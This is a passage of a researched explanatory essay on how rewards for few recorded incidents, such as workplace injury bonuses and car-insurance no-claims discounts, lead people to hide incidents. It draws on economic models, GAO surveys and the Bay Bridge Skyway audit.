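# Rewards for Clean Safety Records and the Suppression of Incident Reports

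## What a safety record counts, and when hiding an incident pays

A clean-record reward is money, a prize, a discount or a contract advantage given to a person or firm with few or no recorded incidents over some period. A factory may raffle off a pickup truck among the crews that finish the year without an injury. A government may pay a contractor extra for a low injury rate, and car insurers commonly lower the premium of a driver who makes no claims. Payers generally offer these rewards because accidents are costly, careful behaviour is hard to observe, and a count of accidents looks like a usable substitute for watching people work or drive.

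Whoever rewards a clean safety record sees the record and not the accidents. A falling count can mean fewer incidents or fewer reports, and it is impossible to tell which from the count alone. *Workplace accidents and workplace safety* (Palali and van Ours, 2017) makes this point about European accident statistics, which do not always track safety because workers who fear for their jobs leave accidents unreported. Rewarding a low count therefore encourages some mixture of prevention and silence. The proportions depend on what the person with the bad news stands to gain or lose by reporting it, whether that person is a driver with a dented bumper, a roofer with a sore back or an executive at an AI company.

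### What goes into the record

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, uses "incident" in its *Incident Investigation* to mean a death, an injury, an illness or a close call. It prefers the word to "accident", which suggests to many people bad luck that nobody could have prevented. A close call, or near miss, is an unplanned event that caused no injury or damage but could have, according to a fact sheet by OSHA and the National Safety Council cited in the University of Utah's *A near miss*.

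The legal record is much narrower. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General recording criteria*, an employer must log a work-related injury or illness if it leads to death, days away from work, restricted duties or a transfer to another job, loss of consciousness, or medical treatment beyond first aid. The employer must also log cancer, chronic irreversible disease, a broken bone or a punctured eardrum once a clinician diagnoses it, even if the worker misses no work. An injury that meets these criteria is called a recordable injury. According to the Texas Department of Insurance, OSHA encourages employers to record near misses but does not require it.

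Now let N stand for the number of incidents that really happened and that belong in the record under its own rules. Let p stand for the reporting rate, the share of those incidents that end up there, and R for the recorded count. Then

R = N × p

This is true by definition, and it is useful mainly because it shows how little we can learn from R alone when the other two quantities are unknown.

Suppose a factory has 100 recordable injuries in a year and logs 60% of them. Management then announces a bonus for a low count. The next year there are 95 injuries, but the factory logs only 40% of them, or 38. The recorded count has fallen by 37%, while actual injuries have fallen by 5%. The two effects multiply (38/60 is 0.95 for fewer injuries × 0.67 for less reporting), and on a logarithmic scale safer work accounts for about a ninth of the drop. The log would look the same if reporting had stayed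 at 60% and injuries had fallen to about 63.

The recorded count can also rise when a workplace becomes safer. Suppose the factory had instead cut its injuries from 100 to 90 and raised the share reported from 60% to 80%. Its log would have risen from 60 injuries to 72, and a manager whose bonus depended on a lower count would have lost it.

Suppression here means any fall in p caused by incentives or fear. Other things, such as a confusing new form, can also lower p.

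### The decision to report

Somebody has to decide to report, and in most workplaces that is first of all the injured person. Four quantities matter:

- B is the reward lost by reporting.
- v is what the report is worth to the person who makes it: medical care, compensation, a hazard that the employer then fixes.
- q is the detection rate, the chance that someone else later finds an unreported incident.
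- S is the penalty if that happens.

A worker who reports gets v and gives up B. A worker who hides the injury keeps B and faces an expected penalty of q × S. Reporting therefore pays when

v + qS ≥ B

Some invented numbers show how this sorts injuries by size. Let the bonus be $500 and the penalty for hiding an injury $2,000.

| Injury | v | q | qS | v + qS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut hand | $100 | 5% | $100 | $200 |
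| Strained back | $300 | 20% | $400 | $700 |
| Broken wrist | $5,000 | 95% | $1,900 | $6,900 |

With a $500 bonus at stake, the worker hides the cut hand but reports the strained back and the wrist injury. At $1,000, the worker hides the strained back too, but no plausible bonus would make hiding the wrist injury worthwhile. Small incidents go unreported first because less severe injuries need less care and other people are less likely to notice them. A near miss is the least severe incident of all, since it leaves no injury to treat or discover, and repairing the hazard may only benefit a stranger on the next shift. If a reward counts near misses, they are likely to be the first incidents workers stop reporting.

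Penalties are a weak remedy for hiding minor injuries. With a 5% chance of detection, the penalty would have to reach $8,000 before the worker with the cut hand found it worthwhile to report the injury and give up a $500 bonus.

Economists who study accident statistics have modelled similar rules. In *Are recessions good for workplace safety?*, Boone and van Ours (2006) assume that a firm learns of an accident only if the worker reports it. Reporting brings compensation that grows with the harm, but it also raises the worker's risk of losing the job, which is the B in their model. The worker therefore reports only accidents above some level of harm. They also quote a 1989 OECD remark that workers may hide injuries for fear of losing attendance bonuses. In *Recessions are bad for workplace safety*, Boone, van Ours and colleagues (2011) replace v with prevention. For example, a nurse who strains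 her back lifting a patient reports it, and the hospital gives her a colleague to help or a bed with a lifting device. If she doesn't report it, the accident statistics are wrong and the hospital also leaves the hazard in place.

Boone and colleagues estimated B using Austrian data on male manual workers in larger manufacturing firms between 2000 and 2006. Workers who had reported an accident in the past twelve months were 0.15 percentage points more likely to lose their job in a given month, an increase equal to a fifth of the average monthly risk of 0.75%. The increase was among workers with moderate injuries. Those with severe injuries faced no significant increase, which Boone and colleagues attribute to the legal protection that many of them gain as disabled employees.

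A crew bonus gives an injured worker more reason to stay quiet, because reporting also costs colleagues money. If twenty people each get $500 for a quarter without a recordable injury, one who reports a strained back costs the other nineteen $9,500 in total. Suppose the injured worker gives the colleagues' loss a tenth of the weight of a personal one, out of loyalty or to avoid resentment. The effective B is then $500 + $950, or $1,450, and the strained back from the table goes unreported even though the cash bonus has not changed. The same pressure can also prevent injuries, since the nineteen have a reason to tell the twentieth to clip on a harness. Surveys of workplaces with such prizes have tried to determine which effect is larger.

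Under an all-or-nothing bonus, a crew that logs one injury loses the quarter's money, so B drops to zero and further reports cost the crew nothing more until the next quarter begins.

### Drivers who pay for their own dents

Motor insurance is the best place to study the decision to report or hide an incident, because insurers keep good data and publish how much the reward is worth. Under a bonus-malus system, the premium falls after each claim-free year (the bonus) and rises after a claim in which the driver was at fault (the malus). In the standard version, the premium depends on the number of claims, not their size. A driver who scrapes a neighbour's door therefore has to compare the repair bill with several years of higher premiums.

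The Belgian actuary Jean Lemaire used the name "hunger for bonus" for drivers' habit of paying for small accidents themselves to keep their premiums down. His *La soif du bonus* (1977) calculates when this saves the driver money. A driver who doesn't report an accident pays for the repair plus the expected future premiums of someone with no new claim. A driver who reports it pays the expected future premiums of someone with one more claim. The limit is the repair cost at which these totals are equal, and below it the driver saves money by not reporting. Both totals also depend on future accidents and which of them the driver reports, so Lemaire starts with a guess at the limits, calculates the expected cost, improves the limits, and repeats the process.

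He applied the method to the scale that Belgium had imposed on all insurers in 1971. It had 18 steps, from 60% of the base premium to 200%. A claim-free year moved a driver down one step, a first claim moved them up two, and each further claim in the same year moved them up three. With a base premium of 10,000 francs, a private motorist entered at a step costing 8,500 francs a year. After an accident early in the year, that motorist's best policy was to pay for any loss up to 8,915 francs, slightly more than a year's premium. This meant leaving 72% of accidents unreported. Drivers already at the cheapest step had less to lose by reporting, and their best policy was to hide about 35%.

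In Lemaire's model, 40.85% of accidents go unreported in the long run, once drivers have spread out over the scale, and the claims the insurer sees fall from 0.21 to 0.1242 per driver per year. In the identity, N is 0.21 and p is about 59%. The model holds the accident rate N fixed, so the entire 41% improvement in the insurer's record comes from drivers not reporting accidents.

That figure is a benchmark that assumes drivers calculate perfectly, and real drivers do not. Lemaire mentions a Swiss study in which reported claims fell by up to 30%. Still, the basic result has lasted. In *A Comparative Analysis of 30 Bonus-Malus Systems*, Lemaire and Zi used the size of the hunger for bonus as one measure for comparing the tariffs of 22 countries. Current work still finds a cut-off. Enzi and Thonhauser (2026), in *To report or not to report*, compute it for a policyholder who cares about final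 wealth, and *Optimal Underreporting and Competitive Equilibrium* (2026) proves that exactly one best cut-off exists even when two insurers compete for the driver.

No-claims discounts may make people drive better as well as discourage them from claiming. An insurer's records list claims, not collisions, so a fall in claims could reflect either effect or both. Economists call the first effect ex ante moral hazard (the incentive changes the risk of a loss) and the second ex post moral hazard (the incentive changes whether the insured person claims for a loss that has happened). In *Better Safe than Sorry?* (2008), Abbring, Chiappori and Zavadil tried to separate the two using a large Dutch insurer's records from 1995 to 2000.

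The Dutch scale had twenty classes, and the study relies on the fact that a claim cost drivers more in some classes than in others. A driver in class 8 paid 50% of the base premium. The next year's premium fell to 45% after a claim-free year and rose to 80% after a single claim, so a claim made it 78% higher than it would otherwise have been. Drivers near the top of the scale had classes to spare, and drivers at the bottom had little left to lose, so a first claim cost most in the middle. If incentives matter, each driver's claim rate should change as the cost of the next claim changes. Across roughly 123,000 contracts, claim rates were lower when the incentive to avoid a claim was stronger, and the main test rejected the hypothesis of no effect at every conventional level.

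That result alone could still reflect careful driving. The evidence that drivers kept quiet about losses comes from an unusual clause in the contracts, which required them to report every insured loss promptly but let them withdraw a claim within six months and escape the malus. Drivers withdrew 2,463 of 34,491 at-fault claims, about 7%, all for losses that had certainly happened. The share withdrawn was small at both ends of the scale and large in the middle, where a claim cost most. It should have been about the same in every class if drivers were withdrawing claims merely because the damage turned out to be less than their deductible. Among drivers in the high classes, for whom the first claim in a year had raised the price of the next, second claims also tended to be larger than first claims, as expected if people raise the cut-off below which they pay for losses themselves.

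Abbring and colleagues conclude that at least some of the response is unreported loss, but their data don't support a stronger conclusion, and they do not say how much. The 7% is best read as a minimum, since a driver who settled in cash at the roadside left no claim to withdraw. Several of their looser tests lacked the power to detect anything, because few drivers have two accidents in a year. The result may not hold elsewhere. *Moral Hazard and Dynamic Insurance Data*, by Abbring and Chiappori, applied a related approach to French car insurance and found no evidence of moral hazard of either kind.

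Hunger for bonus, in which drivers leave small claims unreported to keep their discount, does limited damage in insurance. The driver pays for the dent, the insurer saves some paperwork, and little could have been learned from the claim. The insurer loses an accurate picture of risk, because it has what *True claim amount and frequency distributions within a bonus-malus system* describes as a censored view of its claims, but actuaries can try to reconstruct the missing part. In a factory, the missing reports matter more, because an unreported cut may have come from a machine that later causes a much worse injury.

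### Four routes to a clean record

The simplest way to keep an injury off the record, and the one the inequality describes, is for the injured person to tell nobody. This takes no conspiracy, and the person who keeps the log may be honest.

Reclassification happens after an incident has been reported, when someone assigns it to a less serious category without disputing that it occurred. In US injury records, the most heavily used distinction is between first aid, which is left out of the log, and medical treatment, which is recorded. The Code of Federal Regulations defines the distinction by listing procedures. Closing a gash with butterfly bandages is first aid, but stitching it is medical treatment. Taking an over-the-counter painkiller at its ordinary dose is first aid, but it becomes medical treatment if a doctor recommends taking it at prescription strength. Elastic back belts and massage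 count as first aid, while belts with rigid stays and physiotherapy count as medical treatment.

Most of these choices are usually innocent, since butterfly strips are the right treatment for many cuts. Suppression begins when someone chooses the treatment to protect a bonus. The rule addresses some of the dodges: first aid is still first aid when a doctor is involved, and medical treatment that a doctor recommends counts even if the worker refuses it. But when two doctors disagree about whether a worker should stay at home, the employer may decide which opinion is more authoritative and record the case accordingly.

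Falsification means writing down something untrue, for instance that a worker fell at home, or that someone worked a shift when they were in bed. It leaves a document, and often someone else knows the entry is false, so both q and S are higher than for the other routes. A crackdown on false entries alone would probably push people towards a method that is harder to detect.

The last way to keep a record clean is to avoid finding out about injuries. A record includes only what somebody found out, and people who benefit from a short record have little reason to look. The federal rule on weekend injuries shows how this can work without anyone lying. If a worker gets hurt on Friday, has the weekend off and returns on Monday, the employer has to record lost days only if a clinician says the worker should not have worked on Saturday or Sunday. (The injury may still be recordable on other grounds,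 such as stitches.) An employer who sends the worker to a clinic on Friday afternoon may get that information, but one who says "see how you feel on Monday" probably won't, and the log will then show no lost days and still comply with the rule. Not looking is also the hardest method to punish, because there is no record of a hidden incident for anyone to find.

### How to tell suppression from safety

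The recorded count R can fall because there are fewer incidents (N) or because each is less likely to be reported (p), so R alone cannot show whether safety has improved. One check is to look at events too severe to hide. For a death, p is close to 1 whatever the bonus, so the recorded number follows the real number. If recorded minor injuries fall steeply and deaths do not, the likely reason is that a smaller share of minor injuries is being reported.

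Boone and van Ours compared fatal and non-fatal accidents to study why recorded workplace accidents fall during recessions. Work may become safer, with less overtime and fewer novices, or workers afraid of unemployment may stop reporting accidents. If work becomes safer, deaths should fall along with injuries. Using 314 yearly observations from 16 OECD countries, and allowing for each country's level and trend, they found that a 10% rise in the unemployment rate (from 5% to 5.5%, say) went with a fall of about 3.2% in the non-fatal accident rate. For fatal accidents the fall was 0.3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hours worked and the change in employment, which should matter if fatigue or inexperience explained the pattern, had no significant effect on either rate.

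Deaths are rare. A whole country has enough of them for statistics, but a factory with 60 recorded injuries a year may go decades without one, so its count of zero proves nothing. Researchers usually deal with this by also counting injuries that put someone in hospital. In Austria, Boone and colleagues separated severe accidents, which led to a hospital stay, a disability pension or death, from moderate ones, which led only to days off work. When a firm was laying off more people than usual (one standard deviation more), its workers became 2.1% less likely to report a moderate accident, while reports of severe ones did not change. The pattern fits suppression, but the effect is small, and the result for severe accidents is less certain because there were only about 4,000 of them, compared with 60,000 moderate ones.

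A more direct way to estimate p is to take a list of injuries drawn up by someone with no stake in the bonus, such as a hospital, and check how many also appear in the employer's log. If the hospital treated 50 of the factory's workers for recordable injuries and the log contains 20 of them, p is roughly 40%. The Dutch insurer already had such a list, because it kept withdrawn claims in a separate file. Household surveys can also work. Boone and van Ours predicted that accidents workers describe to a survey interviewer, out of the employer's sight, would show no dip in recessions, but they had no such survey to check. This method can overestimate p because the same fear can keep an injury off both lists. A worker who hides an injury from the foreman may also tell the emergency room that it happened in the garden.

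The third test needs only the record itself. Suppression removes minor incidents first, so the recorded ratio of minor to severe events falls. Suppose that 10 of the invented factory's injuries each year are severe and always logged. In the first year the log holds those 10 and 50 minor ones, a ratio of 5 to 1. In the second it holds 10 and 28, or 2.8 to 1, although the real ratio has barely changed (9 to 1, then 8.5 to 1). Lemaire found a similar shift in Belgian accident data. He based his calculations on 225,330 accidents from 1970, the year before the new tariff, two-fifths of which had cost less than 3,000 francs. He rejected newer figures as visibly contaminated by the hunger for bonus, because drivers were reporting fewer accidents and the share of cheap ones had shrunk by more than inflation could explain.

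The ratio of minor to serious injuries has to come from one record kept under one set of rules. In 1990, deaths made up 0.07% of recorded workplace accidents in Finland and 2.4% in Ireland. Part of that gap comes from different definitions rather than hidden injuries, because Ireland counted an injury only if it kept the worker off the job for at least four days, while Finland required three. The ratio can also fall without anyone hiding injuries. If a firm hands out cut-resistant gloves, it will have fewer cut hands and as many falls from scaffolding as before, and its log will show the same shift as the log of a firm whose workers hide minor cuts.

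## Prizes and bonuses for low injury rates at work

Much of the American evidence on injury bonuses comes from two reports by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) distinguishes two kinds of programme. A rate-based programme pays when the number or rate of reported injuries over a period is low, for example $100 to every worker after a year without a reported injury. A behaviour-based programme pays for actions, such as pointing out a hazard or suggesting an improvement, and pays the same whether or not anyone got hurt.

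### Who gets the prize, and who loses it

The prizes are often small. Employers hand out cash, meals, gift cards and plaques, and GAO's questionnaire for manufacturers also listed bingo games and scratch cards as options. David Michaels, then the head of OSHA, complained in a letter to GAO about pizza parties and raffles for a television or a truck. He added that employers with such schemes often also pay their managers to keep injury rates low.

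GAO estimated that nearly three-quarters of the manufacturers with a rate-based programme rewarded workers for having no reported injuries, 40% for a low number or rate, and 23% for a reduction (some did more than one of these). A target of zero puts pressure on even the first injured worker not to report. Under a low-rate target, a crew can report a few injuries and still get the reward, but the pressure builds as the count approaches the limit.

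A reward for reducing recorded injuries requires each year's count to be lower than the last. Suppose a plant has 20 recordable injuries a year and logs 12 of them. To show an improvement the next year, it must log 11 or fewer. If the work becomes no safer, workers have to hide at least nine injuries that year and at least ten the year after.

Behaviour-based programmes avoid this problem because no money depends on the injury log. In the reporting inequality, paying workers to point out hazards raises v, the value of making a report, while B stays at zero because a worker who reports a broken wrist forfeits no bonus. However, the employer may be paying for activity that prevents no injuries. Nearly 70% of manufacturers with such programmes rewarded safety suggestions, for instance, and repeated suggestions about the same minor problem do not make anyone safer.

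GAO surveyed a random sample of 1,000 manufacturing sites, of which 663 replied. It estimated that, in 2010, 25% of US manufacturers had some incentive scheme, 22% had a rate-based one (95% confidence interval roughly 18% to 27%) and 14% had a behaviour-based one. Forty-five percent of plants with 250 or more workers had a rate-based scheme, compared with 12% of those with 11 to 49. These figures may well have changed, since OSHA has revised its position on such schemes more than once.

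Almost no manufacturer relied on an incentive scheme alone. An estimated 69% disciplined workers for unsafe behaviour, and 56% tested workers for drugs and alcohol after an incident. A worker who expects to fail the test has a reason to hide a sprain even without a bonus. GAO found one study of this, by Alison Morantz and Alexandre Mas, which used evidence from a large retail chain. It suggested that testing after accidents may discourage workers from reporting minor injuries that are easy to hide. In a factory with a bonus, a disciplinary policy and a drug test, any of the three could lead workers to hide injuries, and the injury log doesn't show which one did.

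Some of the pressure to offer these bonuses comes from a manufacturer's customers, who sometimes ask for its injury rate before they sign a contract. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38% of those whose customers had asked for the rate had a rate-based programme, compared with 13% of the others. Large firms probably get asked more often and also run more of these programmes, so the gap doesn't prove that customers cause the bonuses. But a manufacturer that could lose a contract over its injury rate has a reason to pay its workers for a low one.

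### The Bay Bridge Skyway

The best-documented site is the Skyway, a $1.7 billion section of the new eastern span of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge. A joint venture called Kiewit/FCI/Manson (KFM) began building it in 2002. In 2005, newspaper articles questioned KFM's remarkably low injury rate, and state legislators asked the California State Auditor to investigate. The auditor's report was *San Francisco-Oakland Bay Bridge Worker Safety* (2006).

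The auditors calculated injury rates from the contractors' own logs, as recorded injuries per 100 full-time workers per year:

| Project | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyway (KFM) | 2.36 | 1.75 | 1.47 |
| Benicia–Martinez Bridge | 0.62 | 0.52 | 1.65 |
| Bay Bridge West Span retrofit | 12.89 | 9.96 | 3.26 |
| Carquinez Bridge | 14.98 | 15.42 | finished |
| Richmond–San Rafael retrofit | hours unknown | 8.42 | 12.43 |
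| The four other projects combined | 8.50 | 7.85 | 8.67 |
| US highway, street and bridge construction | 6.7 | 7.4 | 6.3 |

KFM logged 16 recordable injuries on the Skyway over the three years, compared with about 80 expected for the same hours at the combined rate of the other projects.

KFM rewarded clean safety records in several ways. Workers could earn awards for avoiding recordable injuries, and the whole project had lunches with prize draws when it met its injury-rate goals. Under the "Pile Head Welding Incentive Plan," each worker on a foundation crew could receive $200 to $600 when the crew finished one of the 28 boxes that hold the bridge's piles in place. The amount depended on schedule and productivity, and the crew got nothing if it had a recordable accident or if poor workmanship required critical weld repairs.

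This plan paid for speed and took the money back after an injury. If a crew rushed and someone was hurt, the crew would already have earned much of the bonus it would lose by reporting the injury honestly. The foreman had more to lose from a report than anyone else on the crew, because the foreman's share was double a worker's. For an imaginary crew of ten on the top award, one recordable injury would cost the workers $6,000 and the foreman another $1,200. Under KFM's rules, injured workers had to report at once to their foreman or superintendent, and the superintendent's bonus also depended partly on the injuries that happened under his watch.

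The auditors then looked for injuries missing from KFM's log. They surveyed 565 current and former workers, of whom 139 replied, and checked medical records, state inspectors' notes and California's database of workers' compensation claims. They found 15 injuries that seemed to meet the recording criteria but were not in the log, which listed 23 up to September 2005. Twelve of the 15 were in the compensation database. If all 15 belonged in the log, KFM had recorded at most 23 of 38 injuries, or 61%, because the auditors may have missed others.

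KFM disputed each of these cases. The disputes show how an injury can go unrecorded without anyone giving a false account of it. A welder hurt his elbow in August 2003, and a doctor told him not to climb or use his right arm for 21 days. KFM said the injury was not recordable because he could still perform his routine job. The welder said he had spent about a week on light duty, working on heat blankets and walking around doing odd jobs. State rules require employers to record an injury that keeps a worker from even one routine function of the job.

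In another case, a grinder hit a worker, who marked "No" for injury on that day's time card. The next morning the worker's neck stiffened and the arm began to ache and tingle, and nine days later a doctor prescribed medication and restricted duties. KFM cited the time card as a reason for not recording the case. A daily declaration like this gives the employer a signed denial of injury even when symptoms don't appear until the next day, though it looks like diligent record-keeping.

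Illnesses were even harder to confirm. The compensation database listed eight cases of toxic fume exposure on the Skyway from the spring and summer of 2004. A state inspection had found that welders breathed more manganese than the legal limit, which KFM denied. A psychologist later diagnosed neuropsychological injuries in some former workers referred by their lawyers. KFM denied that these injuries were recordable or related to its work.

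The auditors had no authority to decide which injuries were recordable, so they passed the cases to Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency. Four months later, the agency concluded that KFM had failed to record, or had recorded inaccurately, as many as 13 injuries, according to EHS Today's *Bay Bridge Contractor Failed to Report Injuries, Cal/OSHA Concludes* (2006). One worker had lost consciousness after a blow to the head, and another had been disabled by a fall from a flatbed truck. Cal/OSHA proposed $5,790 in penalties, including $5,000 for a wilful violation. A spokesman for Kiewit, the largest partner, said the venture would appeal against citations based on "record-keeping and paper-processes only".

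Eleven of the 13 injuries happened in 2004. Even if KFM had left all eleven out of its log, adding them would more than double that year's rate, from 1.47 to about 3.5, which is still well below the 8.67 on the other bridges and the 6.3 for the industry nationally. The injuries that investigators found would explain between a quarter and a third of the gap between the Skyway and the other bridges.

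Several things could explain the rest. Investigators may have missed other injuries, since three-quarters of the workers surveyed never replied. The Skyway may also have been a safer place to work. KFM trained its workers extensively and had foremen write a hazard analysis before each operation, and the auditors judged that its safety programme followed best practice in many ways. Under an informal partnership, KFM gave Cal/OSHA inspectors extra access to the site, and they did not issue citations for hazards that KFM fixed promptly. The inspectors got about 200 hazards fixed this way. Of the 139 workers who answered the survey, 47 praised the safety programme.

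The comparison is also weak. Kiewit ran the Benicia–Martinez project, which had an even lower rate than the Skyway in 2002 and 2003. FCI, another KFM partner, was part of the venture at Carquinez, where the rate was about 15. The low rates seem to be associated with Kiewit, which could mean that it builds more safely or that it records fewer of its injuries.

Cal/OSHA's acting chief defended the site by pointing out that nobody had died there and that very few people had suffered serious injuries. But the Skyway project was too small for the absence of deaths to be good evidence of safety. KFM's logs for 2002 to 2004 cover about 975 full-time years of work. Even at ten times the average death rate for American workers, a site of that size would more likely than not have had no deaths.

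The Skyway case is stronger evidence that injury reports were suppressed than that the bonus suppressed them. Twenty-four survey respondents had been hurt on the project and felt pressure not to report it. Fourteen workers mentioned fear of losing their jobs or of milder retaliation, and only five mentioned the incentives. The survey didn't ask about incentives, so five is probably too low. Still, the bonus was one of several pressures and, by the workers' own account, not the main one.

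Whatever the motive, the company risked little money. The proposed fine for 13 injuries was smaller than the $7,200 that the hypothetical welding crew would have shared for finishing a single box. Detection was also labor-intensive. According to a 2008 follow-up to the California State Auditor's *San Francisco-Oakland Bay Bridge Worker Safety*, Cal/OSHA spent more than 400 hours of an inspector's time on the case. The auditors had recommended routine checks for hidden injuries, including comparing employers' logs with the compensation database, but the agency called this impractical without a new computer system and took no action.

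### What doctors and nurses see

An injured worker who doesn't tell the foreman may still see a nurse, and an employer who wants a clean injury log may try to influence the treatment. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) surveyed occupational physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners across the United States, with a margin of error of at most seven percentage points.

Sixty-seven percent of these practitioners had seen workers who feared discipline for reporting an injury. Half knew of incentive schemes at the sites whose workers they treated. Their mixed opinions of the schemes fit the theory rather well. Seventy-two percent said the schemes motivated people to work safely, and more than three-quarters said workers sometimes avoided reporting injuries because of them, so many practitioners must have believed both.

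More than a third of the practitioners said that company officials or workers had asked them for treatment that would keep an injury off the log but was inadequate for the injury. One described a manager who took an injured worker from provider to provider until one would certify that first aid was enough. Company officials had pressed 53% of practitioners to play down injuries, and workers had pressed 47%.

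GAO also checked whether pressure from workers to play down their injuries was associated with incentive schemes. Of the practitioners who had felt such pressure, 61% knew of a scheme at a site they served, compared with 41% of those who had not. It follows that, excluding the few who were unsure about the pressure, about 59% of the practitioners who knew of a scheme had felt pressure, compared with about 39% of the rest.

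That is probably the most direct statistical link between incentive schemes and suppression in either GAO report, but it is only suggestive. GAO didn't ask whether the worker who wanted a milder diagnosis was the one with a bonus at stake. Practitioners who serve many large plants are more likely to have come across both a scheme and a worried patient, even if the two are unrelated. The survey also relied on what practitioners noticed and remembered, and it missed workers who never went to a clinic.

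Official checks would have caught few of these cases. OSHA audited the injury records of about 250 worksites a year out of roughly 130,000 in the high-hazard industries it surveyed, so an average site could expect an audit about once in 500 years. Inspectors didn't always interview workers, and when they did, it was about two years after the injury, when many of the workers had left.

### Missing injuries, deaths and the target of zero

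Researchers have estimated hidden injuries nationally the same way the Skyway auditors did, by checking one set of records against another. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys about 241,000 worksites a year, and its injury figures come from the employers' own logs. Several studies cited by GAO compared these figures with workers' compensation claims, hospital discharges and medical records and found discrepancies.

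Suppression does not explain the whole discrepancy, however. In 1999 the BLS survey excluded government workers, who made up 14.7% of the workforce, and the self-employed, who made up 7.3%, so it would have missed their injuries even if every employer had kept a perfect log. BLS also traced some mismatches to claims that arrived after the end of the year and to cases that qualified for compensation even though the worker missed no days of work.

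The second list can also be inaccurate. California's database listed KFM's injured workers under eight different tax numbers and classified them all as clerical office employees, so an automated search for injured bridge builders would have missed them. None of these national comparisons was designed to measure the effect of a bonus. They can show that p is below 1 across the economy, but to blame incentive schemes we would need to know that p is lower where employers pay for a clean record.

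Another approach is to compare injuries with deaths. GAO noted that the US rate of non-fatal injuries and illnesses generally declined from 1992 to 2007, while the death rate fell until 2001 and then stayed roughly flat. The later years look like the pattern that Boone and van Ours found in recessions. But OSHA introduced new recording rules in January 2002, just as the two trends diverged, and a new definition can change the injury count without affecting the death count. Only about a quarter of manufacturers ran any incentive scheme, so bonuses would need an enormous effect on reporting to drive the national trend.

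GAO opened its 2012 report with the March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers and injured 180. The refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low injury rates, and an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting potentially risky conditions. The panel's finding was about reprisals, not the bonus, and a single case can't prove that bonuses suppress warnings. But the case does show a limit of basing bonuses on injury rates. A leaking valve or faulty gauge may injure nobody until it causes a major accident, so such a bonus doesn't reward workers for reporting one.

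Companies that aim for "zero accidents" use the most extreme form of rate-based reward, and arithmetic can partly substitute for evidence about it. If recordable injuries occur independently at 8 per 100 workers per year, roughly the rate on the other Bay Area bridges, a crew of 20 would average 0.4 injuries a quarter and have none in about two quarters out of three. Zero is therefore a realistic target for a small crew, and one that reports every injury will often win the prize.

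A site with 500 workers would have about ten injuries in the same quarter. Its chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000, and the first would happen after nine days on average. If management offers the whole site a prize for a quarter without injuries, someone will almost certainly be hurt within weeks, and reporting the injury would lose everyone the prize. Even at the much lower rate that KFM recorded in 2004, which understated the true rate, a site of 500 would have a quarter without injuries only about one time in six.

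A record of zero injuries at a large, dangerous site should make us suspicious, but we can learn very little from the same record in a small crew. A site-wide target of zero also gives the least incentive to the sites that most need to improve, because a site that cuts its injuries from ten a quarter to five wins nothing despite the improvement.

### The case for paying for low rates

Defenders of these bonuses can argue that a shared prize gives a crew a reason to look out for one another. On a scaffold or inside a steel box, where no manager is watching, only the rest of the crew can stop a colleague from taking a shortcut. Most of the injuries that go unreported are minor, so a company might reasonably accept some gaps in its log if the scheme prevents even a few falls. The practitioners in GAO's survey mostly agreed that the schemes make people work more safely, although they also saw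 that injuries were being hidden.

Research has also found lower injury rates at companies with incentive schemes, notably in construction. Each study's reliability depends on whether it counted injuries in a way that the scheme could not distort. A review that OSHA commissioned in 1998 concluded that the older studies did not show whether injuries had fallen or only reports of them.

GAO repeated the exercise for 2001 to 2011. It screened more than 600 abstracts and kept 26 American studies of workplace safety that met its standards, and only six of those evaluated incentive schemes. Three had the recorded injury rate as their outcome:

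- Manish Gangwar and Paul Goodrum (2005) studied construction and found that incentive schemes reduced injury rates. The reductions were short-lived and appeared only a few years after the schemes began.
- Mark Alavosius and colleagues (2009) also found a reduction.
- Jimmie Hinze (2002), again in construction, found lower injury rates with behaviour-based schemes and no effect from rate-based ones.

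Gangwar and Goodrum's result gives these rewards the most support because the fall in reported injuries came years later. Workers can start hiding injuries as soon as the first bonus is announced, whereas new habits take time, so a delayed fall looks slightly more like prevention. But this doesn't explain why the gains faded. Gangwar and Goodrum, like Alavosius and colleagues, also analysed rate-based and behaviour-based schemes together, so neither result shows whether paying for a low rate works. Both teams acknowledged that workers might underreport.

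Hinze separated rate-based schemes from behaviour-based ones and found that rate-based schemes had no effect on recorded injury rates. Prevention and suppression would each lower the recorded rate, so this result is evidence against a large amount of either. However, his sample cannot represent construction as a whole, and he may have missed a real effect. He found a fall under behaviour-based schemes, and because those workers' bonuses did not depend on the injury log, it is more persuasive evidence of prevention than a similar fall under a rate-based scheme would be. Even so, well-run companies may be more likely to choose behaviour-based schemes.

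The other three studies did not use the injury log. Timothy Ludwig and colleagues (2001) studied pizza deliverers' driving and reached no clear conclusion about behaviour-based rewards. Kristy Lauver and Scott Lester (2007) rightly asked about both reported and unreported injuries and near misses, but they too studied only behaviour-based schemes, and found no effect.

The remaining study, by Jean Geiger Brown and colleagues (2005), surveyed nurses in two states about how often people at their workplaces reported injuries, and found that rate-based schemes made no difference. GAO reports that two studies found no relationship between incentive schemes and reporting, but for rate-based schemes that finding is based on this survey alone. A nurse may not know that a colleague has hidden a strained back. A nurse with a bonus of a few dollars at stake also faces a different choice from a welder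 with $600 at stake.

Defenders of rate-based schemes can still make a good argument from the other studies GAO reviewed. Twenty-one of the 26 examined safety culture, meaning how seriously managers take safety and how freely people can talk about it. Sixteen of these found that a good culture was associated with safer behaviour, fewer injuries or more reporting. Four looked at reporting specifically, and three of them found more of it where the culture was good. GAO concluded that a rate-based scheme might not harm reporting in such a workplace. This seems plausible to the extent that workers who trust their managers have less to fear from speaking up. But the bonus still gives them a reason not to report injuries, and a company should ask what the scheme adds if it is harmless only where the safety culture is already good.

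The evidence makes it fairly clear that some workers hide injuries where employers reward low rates, and that bonuses are part of the reason. It is unknown how many injuries they hide because of the bonus rather than because they fear losing their jobs. The evidence that rate-based schemes prevent injuries is weaker, because none of the six studies both isolated such a scheme and counted injuries without relying on reports that the scheme could suppress. A proper test would introduce the bonus at some sites and not at others, then count injuries at all of them from medical records. But experts told GAO that researchers generally cannot get those records.

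## A government customer that paid its contractor for few injuries

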